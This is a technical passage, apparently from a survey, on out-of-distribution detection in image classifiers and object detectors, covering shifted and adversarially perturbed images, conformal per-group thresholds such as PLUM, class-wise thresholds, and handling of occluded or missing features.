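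They ran a second test with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, adding corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. With CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the novel images, the average AUROC was 71.55% for the softmax score and 65.91% for energy. Zhang and colleagues used the same network design without shifted images and got 88.03% and 87.58%. The comparison is approximate because the two groups trained their networks separately and their novel images differ slightly.

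The chest X-ray benchmark of Yang, Zhou and Liu, which adds 375 images from two other sources, gave the lowest AUROCs. The softmax score had an AUROC of 11.31% against CT scans and 32.08% against bone X-rays, so the novel images usually scored as more familiar than the chest X-rays. The paper gives no equivalent result for the original source alone. The score may have failed on those X-rays too, in which case the change of source explains only part of the result.

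### The same test on ImageNet

OpenOOD v1.5 applied the full-spectrum test to a much larger problem. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 45,000 ordinary test photographs. They then added three sets of shifted images of the same classes:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths
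- the renditions in ImageNet-R
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs.

The table gives the AUROC against SSB-hard and NINCO, the two harder novel sets. SHE compares an image's features with stored features of training images, GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and MOS trains the network with its classes arranged in groups.

| Method | Ordinary known images | With shifted known images | Drop |
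|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 60.79 | 15.23 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 12.57 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 10.26 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 6.68 |

Most methods tested lost more than 10 points, and MOS lost the least. On three easier novel sets, the drop was 12.91 points for the softmax score, 7.88 for SHE and 6.76 for GradNorm. The softmax score had the highest AUROC of the four on ordinary images but the lowest once the shifted images were included, so a ranking based on clear photographs may not hold when some images are degraded.

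Including the shifted images also lowered the classifier's accuracy on known images from 76.18% to 54.35%. Many of the alarms would therefore count as successes under the expected-failure rule, but the AUROC does not distinguish them from alarms on correctly classified images.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two networks with much broader training. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can classify a picture from a list of class names without further training. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier trained on its features supplied the class scores. Both used a vision transformer of the same size as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP was substantially better than that classifier at detecting the easier novel sets, whether or not the test included shifted known images, but results on the harder sets were mixed. DINOv2 was better in every comparison.

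This is encouraging for detectors built on large pre-trained networks, but it isn't evidence about occlusion, because none of the added sets was designed to hide parts of objects. Both networks were also trained on very large image collections that may well have included the "novel" classes. If so, their features may have represented those classes better than the features of a network trained only on ImageNet could.

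### Corrupted photographs of known classes against novel classes

*ImageNet-OOD* gives a clearer view of the shifted images because it scores them without mixing in ordinary photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared each shifted set with their 637 novel classes and averaged the results over 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the AUROC for four of the nine scores they tested. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 known classes.

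| Score | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | Drop on ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 28.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

On ImageNet-C, the first three scores were barely better than chance, and the Mahalanobis score was worse. On renditions and sketches, all nine scores fell below 50%, so a sketch of a known object usually looked less familiar than a photograph of a novel one. The maximum logit was slightly better than the softmax score on ordinary photographs but worse on every shifted set. The Mahalanobis score dropped least on ImageNet-C only because it started so low, though it had held up best on the digits.

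Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also report false alarms for only the known images that the classifier named correctly. This answers the objection that the false alarms fall on images the classifier would have gotten wrong anyway. They set the threshold to flag 75% of the novel images and measured the share of correctly named known images that the detector also flagged.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
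|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

Corruption raised the maximum logit's false-alarm rate from about one in six to about two in three, even though the classifier still recognised the corrupted objects. This is possible because corruption can lower all the logits without changing their order.

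One possible explanation is that renditions look less like the training photographs than the novel images do. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network, trained on other pictures, to measure the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet photograph. They divided the ImageNet-R renditions and the novel images into 100 groups each by this distance, then fitted a straight line relating distance to AUROC for each set. At the same distance, the energy score separated renditions from ordinary photographs more easily than it separated novel classes from them. The 95% confidence interval for the fitted AUROC at zero distance was 0.850 to 0.874 for renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 for novel classes. For the softmax score, the two intervals overlapped.

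Researchers changed the framing of a single photograph of an ostrich by zooming in. By both the softmax score and the energy score, the original ranked as more familiar than at least 99% of the novel images. After the zoom, the classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and it still ranked as more familiar than 95.3% of the novel images by softmax score, but only 83.7% by energy score. One picture can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that zooming in can change a score without changing the label.

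These shifts all combine missing features with changes in style. Blur removes fine texture, while a change in brightness may leave every part visible but alter how strongly the network responds to it. An origami ostrich keeps some of the bird's outline but has no feathers. When a dog is half hidden, by contrast, the fur still in view looks normal. The 65.6% false-alarm rate on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't predict the rate for half-hidden dogs, and nobody can convert a corruption strength into the fraction of an object that is visible.

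### Small deliberate changes to known images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from the network, that pushes the output in a chosen direction. It can lower a familiarity score while the whole object stays in view. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that it would be very easy to hide a novel object by raising at least one logit, and that it might also be possible to cause false alarms by lowering enough logits.

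Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tested attacks that cause false novelty and attacks that cause false familiarity in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used Tiny ImageNet, with 20 classes as known and 180 as novel, and a small convolutional network that classified the known classes with about 84% accuracy. The maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered images. They then perturbed only the known images to lower their scores, or only the novel images to raise theirs, in either a single step or many small steps.

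| Images perturbed | Aim | AUROC, one step | AUROC, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Known only | Lower familiarity (false novelty) | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Novel only | Raise familiarity (missed novelty) | 0.12 | 0.01 |

An AUROC of 0.06 means that the ranking was almost completely reversed. The extra steps may not explain the whole fall from 0.34 to 0.06. According to the text, the iterative version had the same limit on the change to each pixel or a smaller one, but a caption lists a larger limit for it, 0.07 against 0.04.

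Raising familiarity was easier than lowering it because one high logit is enough to raise the maximum. If an image has logits of 6, 5 and 1, increasing the 6 to 8 raises the maximum to 8, but reducing the maximum to 4 requires lowering both the 6 and the 5. With 20 known classes, many logits may need to fall together. Enevoldsen and colleagues pushed the median score of the novel images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but could not push the median of the known images below the 1st percentile.

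The outcome was different when they perturbed every image in the same direction, whether it was known or novel. Raising all the scores preserved the AUROC fairly well, while lowering them destroyed the ranking. Suppose a known image scores 10 and a novel one 6. If a perturbation adds 6 to both, the known image still scores higher, at 16 to 12. But a perturbation that lowers scores tends to take more from the known image, which has more familiar features to lose. If the known image falls by 5 and the novel one by 1, both score 5 and the detector cannot tell them apart.

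This comparison concerns only the ranking of scores. Even if the AUROC stayed the same, raising every score could make a detector with a fixed threshold miss novel objects, and lowering every score could cause false alarms.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to detect novel images by how much a perturbation changed the maximum logit. Their score, the maximum logit after the perturbation minus the maximum logit before it, had a best AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the plain maximum logit. The two scores were strongly correlated, and perturbations had much the same effect on known and novel images with the same original logit. The change therefore seems to add little information beyond the original logit.

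These results come from one data set, one small network and the first of five splits into known and novel classes. They are also worst cases, because natural occluders are not placed to lower a score as far as possible. They show that the maximum logit can fall sharply even when no part of the object is hidden, so a low score by itself isn't evidence that features are missing from the scene.

### Detectors trained on perturbed images

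A common defence is to train the detector on perturbed images, but the choice of images to perturb matters. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, point out that two earlier methods, ACET and ATOM, perturbed only outlier images. This protects against missed novelty but leaves known images open to perturbations that cause false alarms. Later methods such as ALOE and HALO perturb both known and outlier images.

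HALO builds on a method for training robust classifiers called TRADES, whose loss for an image x with label y is:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. In the second, δ is any perturbation within a fixed size limit, and KL measures how far the predicted probabilities move when δ is added. Training therefore favors correct predictions that stay stable under the worst allowed perturbation, and the constant β sets the weight given to stability. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted this to detection by also training for stability on outlier images. They added a term, taken from earlier work on classifiers, that discourages stability much beyond the size limit, because excessive stability reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

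On the OpenOOD data sets, HALO's average AUROC was 3.15 points above that of the next-best method on unaltered images. The lead was largest, at 8.99 points, when an attack lowered the familiarity of known images, which is the attack that causes false novelty. It was 6.79 points when an attack raised the familiarity of novel images and 5.44 when it did both. These leads over other methods don't show what share of known images would still raise an alarm at a working threshold.

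It is doubtful whether such training would help with a dog behind a fence. The size limit lets a perturbation change every pixel, but only slightly. A fence slat completely changes a minority of the pixels, which is far outside the range the training covers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested attacks rather than occluders, so the question is open.

Their choice of what to flag may not suit every builder either. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should treat fog over the road as out-of-distribution and slow down. Slowing down is sensible, but a road sign in fog is still a known object under the new-class rule, so a detector trained to flag fog reliably would regularly raise false novelty alarms on such signs.

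## Setting the threshold by size and visibility

A known object that is small or cut off by the image border often gets a lower familiarity score than a large, complete one, so a single threshold flags too many of them as novel. The easiest remedy is to keep the network unchanged and compare each object's score only with those of known objects of similar size and visibility. An object at the edge of the frame then raises an alarm only if its score is low compared with those of known objects at the edge.

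*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* presents PLUM, a method that applies this idea to the boxes an object detector draws. PLUM needs no extra training and no examples of novel objects.

### From a box to a rank

For each box, PLUM takes five steps:

1. It averages the features inside the box, using the last stage of the backbone, the image network on which the rest of the detector builds. A ResNet-50 backbone gives a vector of 2,048 numbers.
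2. It scales the vector to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis score, which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean.
3. It assigns the box to one of eight groups, according to its size (four levels) and whether it touches the image border.
4. It subtracts the score that is typical for a box of that area in that group.
5. It ranks the result, S, among the scores of known objects in the same group.

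The boundaries between size levels are 112, 224 and 448 pixels, measured as the square root of the box's area. Boxes of 230 and 440 pixels therefore share a group, although their typical scores may differ. Step 4 corrects for this by fitting a straight line in each group to predict the score from the logarithm of the area.

PLUM computes the class means and the covariance matrix from the detector's own boxes on half of its training images, the lines from the boxes on another quarter, and the reference scores from the boxes on the last quarter. Nobody has to label these boxes, because PLUM uses the classes that the detector predicts.

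With n reference scores in the group, the rank is:

u = (1 + number of reference scores at or below S) / (n + 1)

Suppose a group has 199 references and 3 of them score lower than the new box. Then u = 4/200 = 0.02, so the box raises an alarm at a 5% target but not at a 1% target.

The 1 in the numerator counts the box itself, so u can never fall below 1/(n + 1). With 49 references, the lowest possible u is 0.02, so no object can raise an alarm at a 1% target. A 1% target needs at least 99 references in the group, and a 5% target needs at least 19. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the two groups of largest boxes had 68 and 97 references. Neither group could raise an alarm at a 1% target, so their false-alarm rate was zero, but they would also have missed any novel object.

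An operator who wants to limit the share of alarms that are false needs many more references. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use the same rank formula with one reference set for all inputs, and prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below a chosen level q. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest of m ranks is at most qk/m, then flags the objects with the k lowest ranks. With q at 10%, it can flag 8 of 1,000 objects only if the eighth-lowest rank is at most 0.0008, which requires at least 1,249 references.

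### What the guarantee promises

At a 5% target, a known object in any group has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. This is true of any score, provided that the object's score is exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning that all orderings of these scores are equally likely. The object is then equally likely to take any rank. With 199 references, PLUM raises an alarm when the object is among the 10 lowest of 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%, for an exchangeable object.

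PLUM satisfies exchangeability only approximately, because its references come from images that the detector trained on and boxes from the same photograph depend on each other. The paper therefore also proves a bound that does not need exchangeability and equals the target plus a correction δ. This correction is the largest amount, at the low end of the scale, by which the share of real known objects scoring below a value exceeds the share of references scoring below it. On validation images, δ was at most 5.2 points in any group with PLUM. With one reference set for all boxes, its largest value was between 21 and 49 points, depending on the detector and data set. At a 5% target, the bound for PLUM's worst group is therefore about 10%.

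Even with exchangeable scores, the guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets a builder might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that a builder has only one set, and its false-alarm rate may exceed the target. With 199 references and a 5% target, the long-run false-alarm rate is between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of sets. With 1,999 references, the range narrows to roughly 4.1% to 6.0%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter ranks whose guarantee holds for the builder's own set with a chosen probability, though detectors using them sometimes catch fewer novel objects.

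PLUM's references may also contain novel objects, since nobody checks them. A training photograph of a dog might include a zebra that the detector takes for a horse. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes the ranking too cautious, because the novel objects take up the lowest places. Suppose 5 of the 199 references are novel and score below everything else. A known object then raises an alarm only if its score is among the 5 lowest of the remaining 195, including its own, so the real false-alarm rate is 2.6% instead of 5%. The detector also misses more novel objects. False alarms can increase if the contaminating objects score higher than the known ones.

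### False alarms by size and border contact

The paper tests PLUM with the widely used object detector Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and BDD100K. The novel objects come from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates across the eight groups at a 5% target, and the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the two collections.

| Compared with | VOC, false alarms | VOC, AUROC | BDD100K, false alarms | BDD100K, AUROC |
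|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 74.2 | 0.0–36.6% | 94.4 |
| Boxes of similar size | 2.5–6.3% | 91.8 | 3.4–36.2% | 96.2 |
| Boxes of similar size and border contact | 0.8–7.4% | 91.8 | 2.6–5.3% | 95.9 |
| The same, with the correction for area | 0.8–7.5% | 93.0 | 2.6–5.8% | 96.3 |

On PASCAL VOC, size accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On BDD100K, one group still had a false-alarm rate of 36.2% until the grouping included border contact. Some of the remaining spread is probably due to chance, since the 0.8% false-alarm rate on PASCAL VOC is only two alarms among 241 small boxes at the border.

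PLUM raises about as many false alarms in total as a single threshold set to flag 5% of known boxes. It flagged 4.9% of them on PASCAL VOC and 5.0% on BDD100K. It raises fewer false alarms on small and border boxes, but it flags some large known objects that the single threshold accepted. Its benefit is that it misses fewer novel objects. With 95% of known boxes accepted, the share of novel boxes also accepted fell from 80.2% to 36.7% on PASCAL VOC and from 38.8% to 19.1% on BDD100K.

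Other scores also produce uneven false alarms across groups. With one threshold that accepted 95% of known boxes, the worst group's false-alarm rate for the softmax score was 12.9% on PASCAL VOC and 46.0% on BDD100K. For the energy score, the rates were 12.6% and 52.9%. A builder can also rank these scores within groups, with the same guarantee.

### Why grouping can raise or lower AUROC

Ranking within groups preserves the order of boxes in the same group, yet it raised the AUROC on PASCAL VOC from 74.2% to 91.8% even without the correction for area. The paper explains this with a toy example in which half of the known boxes and half of the novel ones are small. The distance to the nearest class mean averages 10 for small known boxes and 0 for large ones. Novel boxes average 2 more than known boxes of the same size, and every distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

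| Pair | Chance that the known box looks more familiar |
|---|---|
| Known and novel box of the same size | 0.921 |
| Small known box, large novel box | almost 0 |
| Large known box, small novel box | almost 1 |

In half of all pairs, the two boxes are the same size, and each of the other two rows holds a quarter of the pairs. Ranking all boxes together therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5 × 0.921 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.71. Comparing each box only with others of its size leaves just the first row, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

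A single threshold that accepts 95% of the known boxes flags 10% of the small known boxes and almost none of the large ones. It catches 76% of the small novel boxes but none of the large ones. Using a separate threshold for each size flags 5% of the known boxes and catches 64% of the novel boxes at each size.

Grouping can also lower the AUROC, as it did on BDD100K with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. About a third of novel boxes touched the border, compared with 2.7% of known ones, so border contact alone separated the two with an AUROC of about 65%. Boxes at the border scored low whether they were known or novel, so a single threshold in effect treated border contact as evidence of novelty. It flagged 16.8% of known boxes at the border and 4.6% of other known boxes. PLUM removed this evidence, which reduced the AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4% but cut the worst group's false-alarm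 rate from 19.7% to 6.3%.

Whether that is a real loss depends on where novel objects appear once the detector is deployed. The known boxes came from driving scenes and the novel ones from general photographs, so the difference in border contact may only reflect how people framed the pictures.

### Why a distance score works here

The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the maximum logit in Dietterich and Guyer's 2022 tests, but it succeeds in PLUM, partly because of the layer from which PLUM takes its features. The table gives the AUROC for the same distance at different depths of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

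| Layer | One ranking for all boxes | Ranking within groups, corrected for area |
|---|---|---|
| Early backbone stage (res2) | 72.5 | 86.8 |
| Last backbone stage (res5) | 74.2 | 93.0 |
| Feature pyramid, just after the backbone | 53.9 | 82.3 |
| Last layer before the class scores | 58.5 | 65.0 |
| Class scores | 78.0 | 76.9 |

The layers after the backbone are only for finding and separating the known classes, so training does not favor keeping the information that distinguishes a novel object. The 2022 tests used the layer just before the class scores, and their AUROCs of 45% to 64% are similar to the 58.5% here.

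The choice of layer and the use of grouping also increase each other's benefit. Moving to the last backbone stage added 15.7 points to that 58.5%, and grouping with the area correction added 6.5, but doing both added 34.5. With a single ranking, a builder would have concluded that the class scores were the best place to measure distance. The layer mattered less on BDD100K, where the distance just before the class scores already reached 87.8%.

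PLUM also scales each feature vector to length 1, which Müller and Hein found helpful for ImageNet classifiers. No experiment tests PLUM without this step, so it is unknown how much the scaling contributes to the gain at the last backbone stage. The scaling probably matters little just before the class scores, where an ordinary Mahalanobis baseline averaged 56.7% on PASCAL VOC.

Some of the separation may also come from the source of the images. The paper tested this by scoring boxes that contained only background. If the source made no difference, the AUROC would be 50%, and it was within 6 points of that in three of the four comparisons. With PASCAL VOC as known and OpenImages as novel, it reached 73.5%, so PLUM could partly distinguish the collections from background alone. Its 94.5% on the objects in that comparison is therefore probably too favourable.

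### Cut-off and hidden objects

Holding the false-alarm rate at 5% for cut-off objects requires a lower threshold for them, and a cut-off novel object may also show less of what makes it unusual. AUROC was generally lower at the image border. For boxes between 224 and 448 pixels on PASCAL VOC, with MS-COCO as novel, it was 94.2% away from the border and 88.6% at the border. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 72% of novel objects away from the border and 52% at the border at that false-alarm rate. For the largest boxes, AUROC was nearly the same, at 92.9% away from the border and 92.7% at the border.

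Border contact is also a crude measure of truncation. A dog whose tail just reaches the edge of the picture falls in the same group as one with only its hindquarters in view. PLUM makes no allowance for a dog behind a fence in the middle of the picture, because it ranks the dog against boxes of the same size that mostly show complete objects. The guarantee covers only the average over that group, so half-hidden dogs can cause far more than their share of the alarms.

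Grouping by visible fraction would address this, but the system would have to estimate that fraction, whereas it can read size and border contact directly from the box. If the builder applied the same estimator to the references, the guarantee would still hold for groups based on the estimated fraction, though not for groups based on the true one. If the estimator classifies a half-hidden dog as fully visible, PLUM still compares it with complete animals.

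The estimator must not infer that a part is hidden just because a familiar feature is weak. If it did, an unknown animal with a strange muzzle would count as a dog with a hidden muzzle, and PLUM would compare the animal with half-hidden dogs and probably accept it.

Finer groups also need more references. Three levels of visibility would turn 8 groups into 24, which need at least 2,376 references for a 1% target, or 99 for each group. If a group is rare and contains only 1% of known boxes, the builder has to collect about 9,900 boxes to get 99 for it.

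### A threshold for each class

Builders can also group inputs by predicted class. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compares one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each. The table gives its results for the maximum logit at a 5% target, with missed novelties averaged over many novel data sets.

| Known classes | Number | False alarms by class, one threshold | False alarms by class, separate thresholds | Novel images missed, one / separate |
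|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5–8.8% | 5.0–5.1% | 39% / 42% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0–24.1% | 5.0–6.7% | 33% / 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0–16.2% | 5.0–6.1% | 73% / 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0–27.1% | 5.1–10.0% | 57% / 65% |

With separate thresholds, a builder should expect less even false-alarm rates than Guarrera and colleagues reported. Their rates on CIFAR-10 varied between classes with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. Chance alone would give about 0.7 points with 1,000 fresh test images per class, so they probably set the thresholds on the images they tested. The uneven rates under one threshold still matter, because a 27% false-alarm rate on an ImageNet class is a real problem for anyone who mostly photographs that class.

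Separate thresholds also keep the overall false alarm rate steady when the mix of inputs changes. In the toy example, a single threshold flags 10% of small known boxes and almost no large ones. If the share of small boxes grows from half to 80%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 8%. With a threshold for each size, it stays at 5%. Guarrera and colleagues make this argument for classes that become more or less common.

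But class thresholds don't help with hidden parts. If the network labels a half-hidden dog a dog, the detector applies the same threshold as for a dog in full view. If the network labels it a wolf, the detector applies the wolf threshold, which may be higher. A builder could group by class as well as by size, border contact and visibility, but the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC would turn 24 groups into 480. Guarrera and colleagues warn that even grouping by class alone is difficult when some classes have few examples.

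### Hiding the same part of the references

Statisticians have a similar problem with tables that contain empty cells. Conformal prediction uses reference cases to put a range around a prediction so that, for example, 90% of ranges contain the true value. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) that the ranges can contain the true value 90% of the time on average, but far less often when the most informative measurement is missing. A separate reference set for each pattern of missing values is impractical, since 10 measurements give 1,023 patterns with at least one value present.

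Zaffran and colleagues instead delete from each reference case whatever the new case is missing. One version uses only the reference cases with no other gaps, which may leave too few. Another uses every reference case, but some then lack more than the new case does, and the ranges tend to be wider than necessary.

The equivalent for a half-hidden dog would be to cover the same part of every reference object and score each one again. Suppose the dog scores 5 and only 1 of 199 uncovered references scores lower. Its rank is 2/200 = 0.01, which raises an alarm at a 5% target. If 79 references score below 5 after the same part is covered, the rank becomes 80/200 = 0.4 and the dog passes. Zaffran and colleagues tested their method on ranges for numerical predictions, so using it for novelty alarms on images is an extrapolation.

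The method is also harder to apply to images because an image does not mark which parts of an object are hidden, the way a table marks its empty cells. Their proof also assumes that values go missing completely at random, meaning that the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the data. Fences break this assumption because they stand in front of dogs more often than in front of aeroplanes. Covering every reference would then give the wrong mix of classes, and using a flat patch to cover them would add the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found.

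*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes two further methods whose proofs need the same assumption, although both methods also worked without it in simulations. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption. The method fills in the gaps in the reference cases with plausible values, applies the new case's pattern of gaps, and then weights the reference cases to correct for the difference between filled-in and real data. The result depends on the accuracy of those weights, which would be difficult to estimate for images.

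Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imputation* that an exact guarantee for every pattern of missing measurements can make the ranges too wide to be useful. One of their methods guarantees the target for each measurement separately, averaged over all cases that lack it. A detector with a similar guarantee would flag at most 5% of known animals with a hidden muzzle and at most 5% of those with hidden legs, but it could flag more than 5% of those with both hidden.

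Another drawback of fixed groups is that an object 39% hidden and one 41% hidden may face different thresholds. In *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) avoid such jumps in the threshold by weighting each reference by how closely its conditions match those of the new case. The weights reduce the effective number of references. If only references within 5 percentage points of the object's visible fraction count for much, 1,000 references spread evenly from fully hidden to fully visible are equivalent to about 100.

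Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* that this weighting can perform worse than ranking against all the references when there are few of them. They add unlabelled new inputs to the weighted comparison, correct for the novel ones among them, and then rank the results against the references again. The final ranks keep the false-alarm rate at or below the target on average over all known inputs, but not separately at each level of visibility.

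## Scoring and training for partly visible objects

Separate thresholds for small or cut-off objects don't change the score, so a dog whose muzzle is hidden still gets a lower familiarity score. Another remedy is to change the score or the network so that it no longer treats a hidden feature as one the object lacks.

### Dividing by what the visible parts could earn

In the invented dog example, ears, muzzle, legs and fur can add 2, 3, 1 and 2 points to the dog logit. A builder who knows which parts are visible can divide the logit by the most those parts can add.

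| Image | Dog logit | Most the visible parts could earn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Dog with its muzzle hidden | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Unknown animal with a strange muzzle, in full view | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| The same unknown animal with its muzzle hidden | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Any animal with doglike legs and nothing else in view | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the half-hidden dog and flags the unknown animal in full view, although their logits are equal.

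The last two rows show the ratio's limits. When the unknown animal's muzzle is hidden, nothing in view distinguishes the animal from a dog, so the detector accepts it. When only the legs are in view, any animal with doglike legs gets a perfect ratio. The detector should therefore also report how much evidence the ratio is based on, which is 5 of 8 points for the half-hidden dog and 1 of 8 for the legs. Below some minimum, it should output "not enough visible".

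Real features have no fixed maximum, but the builder can use each feature's average contribution in clear images of the class. Some contributions are negative, so the total for the visible parts may be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. Subtracting is safer than dividing:

visible shortfallₖ = Σ wₖⱼ(mₖⱼ − zⱼ), summed over the visible features j

Here mₖⱼ is the average activation of feature j in clear images of class k. The shortfall is 0 for the half-hidden dog and 3 for the unknown animal in full view.

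Scores like these also become noisier when fewer features are visible. Suppose each of ten independent features contributes 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When all ten are visible, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.16, and a threshold of 0.74 flags 5% of known objects. When only two are visible, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the same threshold flags 23%. The threshold therefore has to depend on how many features are visible.

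### Hidden features in a distance score

Statistical theory gives the right threshold for a distance score with any number of features. Suppose a known class has ten independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a known object from the class mean then averages 10, and 95% of known objects fall below 18.3.

If a fence hides four features and the network outputs zero for all of them, each adds (0 − 3)² = 9 to the squared distance. Their total of 36 is far above the limit, even before the six visible features are counted. If the detector instead drops the four hidden features, the 95% limit for the remaining six is 12.6. The table compares these two treatments with two others.

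| Treatment of the four hidden features | Average squared distance of a known object | Limit | Known objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 42 | 18.3 | 100% |
| Fill with the class mean | 6 | 18.3 | 0.6% |
| Average the distance over all plausible values | 10 | 18.3 | 2.6% |
| Drop them and adjust the limit | 6 | 12.6 | 5% |

Filling in missing features with the class mean prevents false alarms but makes the detector too lenient. A novel object whose six visible features give a squared distance of 15 passes under the limit of 18.3, although it is well above 12.6, the limit for six features.

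Real features are correlated, so dropping some of them requires deleting their entries from the class mean and their rows and columns from the covariance matrix before inverting it. For normally distributed features, this gives the same distance as filling in each missing feature with its best prediction from the visible ones, so the two approaches differ only in the limit they compare that distance with.

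### Methods for tables with gaps

*Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (Dietterich and Zemicheal, 2018) tests ways of filling or avoiding gaps in tables of numbers. Its ideal is the third treatment above, the average anomaly score over all plausible values of the missing features, given the observed ones. This average usually takes too much computation, so the paper compares five less demanding methods on three detectors.

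Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if a few splits isolate it. LODA averages 100 one-dimensional histograms, each built on a random combination of features. EGMM fits mixtures of bell curves and gives high anomaly scores to points where the density is low.

| Method | What it does with a gap | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | Fills in the feature's overall average | All three |
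| MAP imputation | Fills in the most probable value given the other features | All three |
| Proportional distribution | Follows both branches of a split and takes a weighted average | Isolation Forest |
| Reduction | Uses only small detectors whose features are all present | Isolation Forest, LODA |
| Marginalisation | Removes the feature from the density | EGMM |

One example shows why filling a gap with a feature's overall average can cause a false alarm. Two features rise and fall together, and a point has a value of −3.2 for the second feature but is missing the first. Filling the gap with the first feature's overall average, −1.20, puts the point in a nearly empty region and gives it a high anomaly score. MAP imputation fills the gap with −2.31, which puts the point where normal points are common.

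Dietterich and Zemicheal deleted up to 80% of the values in artificial data and tested benchmarks made from 13 real data sets. Mean imputation consistently did worse than proportional distribution and MAP imputation, which they approximated by repeated regression. Mean imputation did very badly on artificial data with three separate clusters, because the overall average lay far from every cluster. Reduction usually did worse than the other methods even with 10% of the values missing, and its accuracy fell to chance when too few features remained for any of the small detectors.

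Dietterich and Zemicheal recommend proportional distribution for Isolation Forest, MAP imputation for LODA and marginalisation for EGMM. For an untested detector, they would try MAP imputation first. Marginalisation's success surprised them because it resembles reduction in theory. On average, marginalisation was the best method for EGMM once at least 40% of the values were missing.

The experiments deleted about the same share of values from every point, normal or anomalous, so these results concern ranking among similarly incomplete points. A detector in use scores complete and incomplete objects together, and Dietterich and Zemicheal warn that densities over different numbers of features are not comparable. A normally distributed feature with a variance of 1 has a density of about 0.4 at its mean. The combined density for ten such features is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, while for six it is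 about 0.004. An object with four missing values can therefore look about 40 times as likely as a complete one just because it has fewer features.

They advise using a tail probability instead, which is the share of the population whose density is no higher than the object's. Tail probabilities are comparable across different numbers of features. In the earlier example, a squared distance of 18.3 with ten features and one of 12.6 with six both have a tail probability of 5%.

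### Why images are harder than tables

A fence in front of an object hides parts of it without marking which parts are missing. Its edges and textures can also change the features of the parts still in view, whereas an empty cell in a table doesn't change the other values in its row.

The deletions in these experiments were also random, so a missing feature could often be predicted from related ones that remained. But a fence slat tends to hide neighbouring parts together. If it covers the muzzle and the nearest ear, the detector also loses one of the best clues to what the muzzle looked like.

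Even when the builder knows which pixels belong to the fence, the detector must still determine which features those pixels affect. Many networks compute each feature at every position of a coarse grid and then average over the grid. Suppose the grid has 49 positions, and the fur feature is 1 at 30 of them and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.61. If a fence covers 20 positions, 12 of them on fur, and the feature is 0 there, the average drops to 18/49, or 0.37. Averaging over only the 29 uncovered positions gives 18/29, or 0.62, which is very close to the original value.

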